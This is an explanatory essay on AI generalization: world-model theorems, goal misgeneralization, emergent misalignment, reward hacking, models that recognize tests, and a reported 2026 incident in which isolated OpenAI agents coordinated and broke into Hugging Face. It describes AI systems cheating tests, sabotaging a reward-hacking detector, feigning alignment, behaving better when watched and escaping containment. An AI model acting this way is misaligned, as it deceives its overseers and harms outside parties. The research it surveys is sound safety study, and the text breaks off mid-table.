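Winter's objection is strongest in a steady market and weakens as conditions vary. Suppose the price the two bakeries face is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The best possible output would earn an average of about 67 a day. The bakery that follows the card on the wall earns about 23 less than that, while the one whose owner calculates earns only 0.1 less, which is the cost of the arithmetic. Competition would soon drive out the bakery that follows the card. The remaining bakery could also cope with a price of 25, which neither had ever faced, because the same arithmetic gives the right answer there.

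The best reply to Winter is that if conditions vary enough, fixed rules fail, and selection favors a procedure that models the situation and computes a good response. People seem to be an example, since pilots learn to fly aircraft even though natural selection never tested their ancestors on it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) similarly suggests that training an AI system across many environments rewards it for learning how its surroundings work, and that the system could then use that knowledge for tasks it never trained on.

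The argument needs four premises:

1. Conditions vary so much that any short list of fixed responses does badly.
2. A procedure that models the situation and calculates a response does well in all these conditions, and costs less than a list long enough to match it.
3. Some competitor already uses such a procedure or can find it.
4. The procedure also works in conditions that have never occurred.

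### Lists, formulas and calculations

A short list of rules fails in varied environments only if the variation affects which action is best. A bakery may have served a thousand towns that differ in many ways, but if the price in every town was 4 or 6, a card listing the best action for each price is still enough.

Whether competition favors calculating or a list depends on what each costs. Suppose the owner with the card divides the range from 0 to 20 into *n* equal bands and writes one line for each. The average loss from imprecision is about 16.7/*n*² a day. If each line also costs 0.01 a day to maintain, the best card has 15 lines and costs 0.22 a day in total, so calculating is cheaper at 0.1. If a line costs only 0.001, the best card has 32 lines and costs about 0.05, so competition favors the card even though the price varies constantly.

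The premise looks much more plausible when several things vary at once. If the best output also depended on wages, the cost of flour and the weather, a card with 32 bands for each of the four variables would need more than a million lines, while a calculation would need only three more numbers.

However, an owner who gives up the list need not become an optimizer. In this trade the best output always equals the price, so a third owner could bake as many trays as the price. That rule works at every price, including 25, without any calculation of profit. An owner who used it would outcompete both the owner with the long card and the one who does the arithmetic. If the cost of baking *q* trays doubled from *q*²/2 to *q*², this owner would bake ten trays at a price of 10 and earn nothing, while an owner who recalculated would bake five and earn 25. Varying the costs as well would remove the third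 owner, but the replacement would perhaps be someone who divides the price by a cost figure. Varying a condition removes the rules that ignore it, but the surviving rules may still ignore everything that stayed constant.

The third premise can fail even when a general procedure would be highly advantageous. Vromen's firms could not adapt because none of them differed in the right way. Richens and Everitt add a limit on learning. If the training data fit several causal explanations, an incentive to find the correct one does not make finding it possible.

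In conditions that have never occurred, a calculation is only as good as the figures that go into it. If the oven holds 20 trays, an owner who ignores its size will calculate an output for a price of 25 that the bakery can't produce. Nothing in the past would have corrected this mistake. To know whether an agent will cope with new conditions, we therefore need to know how much of its environment it has had to understand to succeed so far.

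### What a driver's choice of tires reveals

Richens and Everitt worked out how much an agent must know to perform well under a very wide range of changes. They describe this knowledge as a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. Such a model can be used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible average.

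The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which mixture it faces. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the conditions that determine its payoff, and that the best decision depends on those conditions.

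Suppose a driver chooses winter or summer tires each evening for a test track, and earns 1 if they suit the surface in the morning and 0 if they don't. Winter tires suit ice, and summer tires suit a surface without ice. When the ground freezes, ice forms 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the payoffs but not this figure can work it out from the driver's choices:

1. With probability *q*, the track's staff freeze the ground. Otherwise they heat the surface so that there is no ice. The driver knows *q*, but not which of the two will happen.
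2. The chance of ice is 0.8*q*, so winter tires are the better choice when *q* is above 0.625.
3. The observer sees the driver's choice at many values of *q*, and notices that it changes at 0.625.
4. At that value both choices must be equally good, so the unknown chance of ice on frozen ground, multiplied by 0.625, equals 0.5. The chance is therefore 0.8.

A similar experiment with the ground kept warm gives the chance of ice on unfrozen ground. If the two chances differ, freezing the ground affects whether ice forms.

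Richens and Everitt prove that a method of this kind works for almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions. If an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the average payoff.

An agent with some regret reveals an approximate model. If the driver's choice may fall short of the best by up to 0.05, the driver may change tires anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer can place the chance of ice only between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with an accurate enough causal model can use it to work out good decisions for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

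But the driver had to choose well at every value of *q*. Suppose the staff had only ever frozen the ground for certain or heated the surface for certain. A driver following a card that read "winter tires if they freeze the ground, otherwise summer tires" would then have had a perfect record. From that record, the observer could infer only that ice is more likely than not on frozen ground. The driver might still choose badly if the staff offered a *q* of 0.6.

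The theorem therefore shows that wide competence implies causal knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect wide competence from an agent that has succeeded in two conditions. Richens and Everitt list the assumption that the agent is robust to a large set of changes as a limitation, though they expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

### Goals that take many steps

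Most agents affect their surroundings, unlike the driver, whose tires don't change the weather. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for agents that act on their surroundings to pursue many different goals. In this theorem, a "world model" is an estimate of the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Researchers also use the term for other things, including the video generators and learned simulators listed in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

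The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

A robot has a worn switch that works 70 per cent of the time. It will press the switch ten times, and must bet beforehand on whether the switch will work more than *r* times or at most *r* times. It succeeds if the bet is right. A robot that chooses well will bet on "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. An observer who sees the bet change at 7 can infer that the switch works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred presses, the bet changes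 at 70, and the range narrows to 69.4–70.4 per cent.

Richens and colleagues use goals like these to estimate every transition probability in the environment from the agent's choices. If the true probability is *p*, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The limit shrinks as goals get longer, even for a fairly incompetent agent. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on every goal with up to 10,001 subgoals. It must still encode *p* to within about 0.02.

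The result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices. An agent can therefore pursue many different one-step goals without learning a world model.

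They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models that simulate environments for other AI agents, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This reading is fair if "general-purpose" means the agent already succeeds at a wide range of long-horizon goals. The theorem does not explain how the agent gained that ability.

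Richens and colleagues answer this by noting that their proof uses only a small part of the goals in the assumption. They suggest that learning a suitable set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to perform any other task in the same environment. This comes closest to deriving wide competence from narrow selection, but the set is not very narrow. By the count in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), its size grows with *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and an *n* of 50, that product is 100,000, and together the goals test every transition in the environment.

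An agent can also have the knowledge without using it. For example, an agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that has correct entries for each of these test goals and none for any other. An observer could calculate every transition probability from the table, so the agent contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But for a goal outside the table, the agent would have no way to choose an action. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

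Nayebi requires good average performance over a stated range of tests instead of good performance on every goal. This is closer to what selection rewards, and Nayebi's results also cover agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. With an average, however, the frequency of each kind of test matters again. An average regret of 0.001 allows an agent to fail completely on one test in a thousand, much as competition had little effect on the bakery that did badly on one day in a thousand.

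What an agent must know also depends on the choices it is tested on. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent bets on whether an event will happen. To make the better bet every time, it only needs to know whether the chance is above one half, so it would bet the same way whether it put the chance at 60 per cent or 90. If the agent must instead choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with many different odds, its choices reveal the actual figure. Nayebi concludes that tests select for the distinctions they require, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make any others.

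### Predicting an agent that has a world model

We can grant the conclusion of the reply to Winter and suppose that selection has produced an optimizer with an accurate model of its training environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer could then predict the optimizer's decisions in other environments. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment and always chooses the decision its model rates best. The observer has complete data from that environment but cannot look inside the agent.

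The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of the patients had a certain blood pressure.

| | Patients with that blood pressure (40 per cent) | Other patients (60 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A helps | half of them | a third of them |
| Treatment B helps | all of them | a third of them |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure of the first group. B helped everyone who had that blood pressure naturally, but it may not help the rest, who may differ from them in other ways.

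Nothing changes for the 40 per cent who would have had this blood pressure anyway, so B helps all of them and A helps half. We can't tell from the training data how either treatment would work on the other 60 per cent once the drug has changed their blood pressure. B could therefore help from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and A from 20 to 80 per cent, so B's advantage over A is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

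Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the training data perfectly. In the first, B would help 80 per cent of the new patients and A only 20. In the second, A would help 80 per cent and B only 40. An AI with the first model would choose B and an AI with the second would choose A, but an observer can't tell from an AI's behavior in training which model it has. Winter's objection therefore applies even to agents that do maximize.

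Some predictions are possible. If more than two thirds of the training patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates, B's worst case would have been better than A's best case, and the observer could have ruled out A. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after a known intervention. Data from several training environments narrow the range further, which supports the idea that broader training makes behavior easier to predict.

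If the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, however much training data there is. Partial information may also be too little. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40 per cent. Even with this figure, Bellot and colleagues' bounds are too wide to exclude either treatment.

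They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from the patients' recovery. Suppose the AI's measure counts at least 90 per cent of recoveries as successes. After the intervention with the second drug, B's advantage by that measure could be anywhere from −64 to +82 percentage points. If nothing is known about how the measure relates to recovery, the range is −100 to +100.

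These limits apply to observers who can see only an AI's behavior. Researchers who could read the AI's causal model directly would not have to infer it from the AI's choices.

### Models, planning and objectives

Varied environments might produce an accurate model of the world, a general ability to plan, or a stable objective. The term "general optimizer" combines all three, but a system can have one without the others.

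The theorems give good support to the first, provided the agent performs well across the wide range they require. There is also evidence that trained networks learn models that work beyond their training data. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the representation of the board they had found inside the network, its predictions changed to match, even for positions that could not have come up in training.

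Planning requires computation as well as a model. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of what each move does to the board, but may still play badly. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem shows that one can compute good decisions from an accurate model, but the agent still has to do so in the time available. Both theorems assume competence over a wide range of situations, so neither can explain where it comes from. Richens and colleagues also note that people handle many new tasks with quick heuristics, and that deliberate planning is not always necessary or even desirable.

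The theorems provide the least support for a stable objective. The 2024 theorem assumes a single known payoff and an agent that does well by it under every change, so it already assumes that the agent keeps pursuing the same thing. In the 2025 theorem, the agent gets a new goal each time and has to drop the old one. A robot that always tried to get the switch to work as often as possible would fail whenever "at most *r*" was the better bet. Training on many goals thus favors agents that pursue whatever goal they receive, rather than agents that keep one objective.

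A varied environment can narrow down what an agent pursues only if it separates the objective from the things that usually accompany it. For mayflies, adding asphalt roads to the environment would separate them, but adding more ponds and meadows would not.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Whether language models pursue goals at all is partly an empirical question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures mostly scored how well a system achieved its goal, which makes a weak system that tries hard look the same as a strong one that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved:

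goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. To estimate what full use of the model's abilities would achieve, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors as large as the model's and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If random towers averaged 15 centimeters, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's 16.5, the model would score 0.75.

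Other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or building such towers while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, although no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

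The models often lost points because they took too few measurements. They could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task, but took less care when it was one step in a larger task. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts that urged it to try harder helped only somewhat. The results are weak evidence about today's systems, partly because the tested models are old. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's replies.

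The consistency across tasks is some evidence that effort toward a goal is a general trait of a model rather than a separate habit for each task. But the instructions for every task stated the goal. Two models could get full scores and still behave quite differently when their instructions don't cover the situation. To find out whether a model has a stable objective of its own, researchers would have to vary the instructions and the surroundings and see what it keeps pursuing.

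## How trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations

The CoinRun agent was trained to find a coin at the far right of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it but still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. If it had got stuck at the first obstacle, it would also have missed the coin, but because it was unable to get through the level.

AI researchers call the agent's failure goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers trained it to achieve. If the agent had gotten stuck instead, the failure would have been capability misgeneralization, in which the system becomes incompetent in the new situation.

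In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past the obstacles and lost more and more points. The agent's competence made the result worse, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

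### Defining the two failures

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who ran the CoinRun experiment, proposed a formal definition. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They compare two kinds of explanation for a trajectory *τ*, the sequence of situations an agent meets and actions it takes. The agent may be pursuing some reward function *R*, or it may be a device *d* that follows a fixed policy and pursues nothing. Each candidate gets a weight *η* in advance, and the probability of the trajectory is

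*G*(*τ*) = Σ *η*(*R*) · *p*(*τ* | *R*) if the agent has a goal, and

*F*(*τ*) = Σ *η*(*d*) · *p*(*τ* | *d*) if it is a device.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment while *G* is on average larger than *F*.

Whether an agent counts as having a goal can depend on the weights given to the possible explanations of its behavior. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor. If its goal is to reach the right-hand wall and it steps toward it nine times out of ten, the probability of this behavior is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it is a device that always steps right, the probability is 1. With a weight of 0.01 for the goal and 0.001 for the device, *G* is about 0.0035 and *F* is 0.001, so the agent counts as having a goal. If both weights are 0.01, *F* rises to 0.01 and the agent counts as a device. Pits at random places in the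 corridor would help to distinguish the two, because the device would soon fall into one.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't use these weights and covers any learning system. A system is capable of a task in some setting if developers could tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could train a new one from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior is consistent only with some other goal. The definition also covers as-if maximizers, because it doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally.

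Even with these definitions, it is often hard to say which failure has occurred, partly because "quickly" has no fixed limit. This matters for the CoinRun agent, because Trinh and colleagues' experiments suggested that its internal state doesn't represent the coin. If it doesn't, one could say either that the agent runs competently toward the wrong thing or that it lacks the skill of noticing coins. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a program that learned to call a tumor malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. One could say that the program competently detects rulers instead of malignant tumors, but a hospital would probably just call it inaccurate.

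### Agents in simple games

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior in CoinRun across several random seeds, so it was not an accident of one training run. They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. When that share was only 2 per cent, agents went for a moved coin much more reliably, and a larger share helped further.

An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2 per cent of its training reward in the levels with randomly placed coins, so even a weak penalty can affect behavior if it is applied during training. Varying the layout of the levels did not help, because it never separated the coin from the end of the level. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins still picked up a moved coin slightly more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so its appearance had some influence on them.

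Another agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent can thus still rely on a cue after training even if the cue is only roughly right. In a third experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had favored color over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method.

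In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had sometimes seen the grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200.

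The 25-step agent caused its own distribution shift by succeeding, much as expanding firms can change the prices that made them successful. In a related experiment, an agent learned to chop trees during deployment. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

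Researchers also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

### What has changed since 2023

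Hadshar reviewed these results in 2023 and called the evidence for goal misgeneralization "currently weak". All the examples she found came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused real-world harm. Researchers could also see only what a system did, not which goal, if any, it had learned. Hadshar left open whether the problem was rare or would appear only in more goal-directed systems.

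Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and experimenters can measure and alter the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. Researchers have also run experiments in training environments that an AI company actually uses, and AI agents have since done damage outside a laboratory.

CoinRun rewarded what its designers wanted, whereas several newer experiments reward or demonstrate bad behavior and then measure how far it spreads. Many of them involve reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the terms researchers use for reward hacking or closely related problems. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two because an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. This distinction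 affects the remedy, since correcting the reward would have stopped an agent from cheating on its tests, but CoinRun's reward had no error to correct.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws that the user had not asked for. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the sort. They called this spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

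Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had said it was for teaching, even though the model learned to produce identical answers. How the training generalized therefore depended on both the code and the context in which the model wrote it.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

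Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 240 sentences for the model to complete. Because any further training can make a model behave a little worse, they counted only the difference between training on insecure and on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two, the large models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one.

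Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early prevented it while keeping more than 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

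That conclusion may be too optimistic. "Not measurably misaligned" means that the test, which another AI model scored, found no statistically significant difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, designed to provoke bad behavior, the Qwen model whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. The change was already present in the model, although ordinary prompts did not reveal it.

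Researchers are also uncertain whether the model gains a new aim or loses an old restraint. Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it to be helpful and avoid harm. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code undoes this earlier training. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that the base model and the one trained on insecure code both gave a harmful answer a fairly high probability, while the assistant suppressed it. He also compared how training on the same flawed code would change the parameters with and without an explanation that the code was for teaching. The two sets of changes were often unrelated or even opposed.

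Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits this account. They also found that two of the three open models that showed the effect with one seed were base models, which fits it less well because those models had little or no such restraint to lose.

If Giordani is right, the model's answers to new questions depend largely on what it had learned before the narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Some of its questions drew more misaligned answers than others, and the activations that a question produced in the original model could help predict how well aligned the answer would be after the narrow training. The training brought out existing differences, much as unusual conditions bring out cryptic variation in plants and animals.

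### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Betley and colleagues showed their model the bad behavior directly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat because cheating earns reward. They used prompts or additional training documents to tell a model about some ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. Then they trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where these tricks worked.

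The model learned to cheat on programming tests, and it also began to misbehave in evaluations that had nothing to do with passing them. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it had to carry out many steps with tools. Its behavior had improved much more in the situations where it received feedback than elsewhere. A wider range of safety training worked better.

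The results show that cheating can spread to quite different behavior in the kind of model companies sell. They don't show how often this would happen in normal training, because the experimenters supplied the tricks and chose environments where those tricks worked.

The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappears. Two models can therefore do the same thing in training and get the same reward, yet behave differently afterwards because only one had permission to cheat.

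In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and a model had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, the models that had discovered this cheated almost every time. They also scored worse on tests of other misconduct, such as whether a model would frame a colleague for a violation or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

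Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same thing in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The method worked by every test of what the model believed. Afterwards, the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating.

The documents were supposed to break the association between cheating and misconduct, but they failed once the model learned to cheat. On a combined score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the difference existed before the models learned to cheat, because the documents alone had worsened one of the test results. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association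 instead. A model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

The spread from cheating to other misconduct is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Taylor and colleagues (2025) found it weak or absent in two Qwen models that had learned from examples of reward hacking. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Researchers still have to test a given model to find out whether it will show either effect.

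### Systematic and incoherent failures

A model that cheats at nearly every opportunity fails in a consistent way. Other failures look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in current models is of each kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

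Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

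Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long ones, although both were about equally accurate.

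As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or increased, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

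A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance stays at 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, while incoherence rises from 20 to 67 per cent. Variance is also easier to reduce when one can repeat a task. Averaging nine independent answers cuts variance to a ninth and leaves bias unchanged, but this doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

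Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks with a known right answer and a sound training objective. They acknowledge that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where the objective is badly specified, as it was in the experiments on cheating.

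The method also measures how much outcomes vary, which can differ from how much aims vary. For example, a burglar who tries a different window every night has the same aim each time. Most of the tasks came from familiar kinds of standard tests, so the results are better evidence about difficulty than about novelty.

### Models that recognize tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and it applies to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in both. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

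However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this affected the models' behavior. Covert actions became less common when a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it treated it as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests.

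If a hypothetical model recognizes 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 4 per cent of the rest, testers will measure a rate of covert action of 0.4 per cent. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 4 per cent, ten times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.4 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

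If a model can tell evaluation from deployment, the two are different environments for it, even when the task is the same. Betley and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would have found little wrong.

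Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognize. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a tool AISI built to simulate the surroundings of a coding agent working inside an AI company. More realistic tests reduce the difference between testing and deployment, but they can't show that the difference is gone, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its output.

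### Games that the player has not seen before

Whether skill carries over to new situations is easier to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and has since published the following scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
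|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50 per cent |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9 per cent |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. Its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also covers a second harness, which helped the model manage what it kept in view during a long game. On the same day, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, so a low score may partly reflect the harness.

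In March, models that could already write complex programs failed almost completely at games that people solve. This is among the clearest examples of capability misgeneralization in current AI. Some doubt remains because players also have to work out the aim of each game, and a model may have played skillfully toward a wrong guess.

Scores have risen since then, but the games may no longer be novel. The foundation scores models on games it doesn't publish, so those games are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. But the type of game has been public since the release at the latest, and a company could have trained a later model on hundreds of similar ones. Each test game would then be new but have familiar features, like a new photograph of a cat. Companies rarely say exactly what they trained their models on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per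 cent comes from practice with such games and how much from a more general ability to learn.

Even if GPT-6 Astra had practiced on similar games, its September score would be good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type. A model that solves a new game after playing a hundred like it has learned something that applies beyond those hundred, and the people who solve all the games have usually played video games before. Testing whether the model copes with unfamiliar tasks in general would require tasks of a type nobody had thought of when its training ended.

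### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

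The agents clearly kept their skills when they left the test setting, but it is less certain whether their aim changed. If training had rewarded high scores, their interest in the scoring program would continue what they had learned, and the reward would be at fault. If training had rewarded them only for solving problems within the rules, they had learned to pursue something else that accompanied those solutions during training. Either history could lead to the same break-in. The motive METR describes fits both, though it makes some other explanations less likely, such as a wish to harm the company.

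### Sorting the results

Few of these results fit only one kind of failure. The table gives the most plausible interpretation of each and the main reason to doubt it.

| Result | Most plausible reading | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the moved coin | Skill retained, aim changed | It may be unable to notice the coin |
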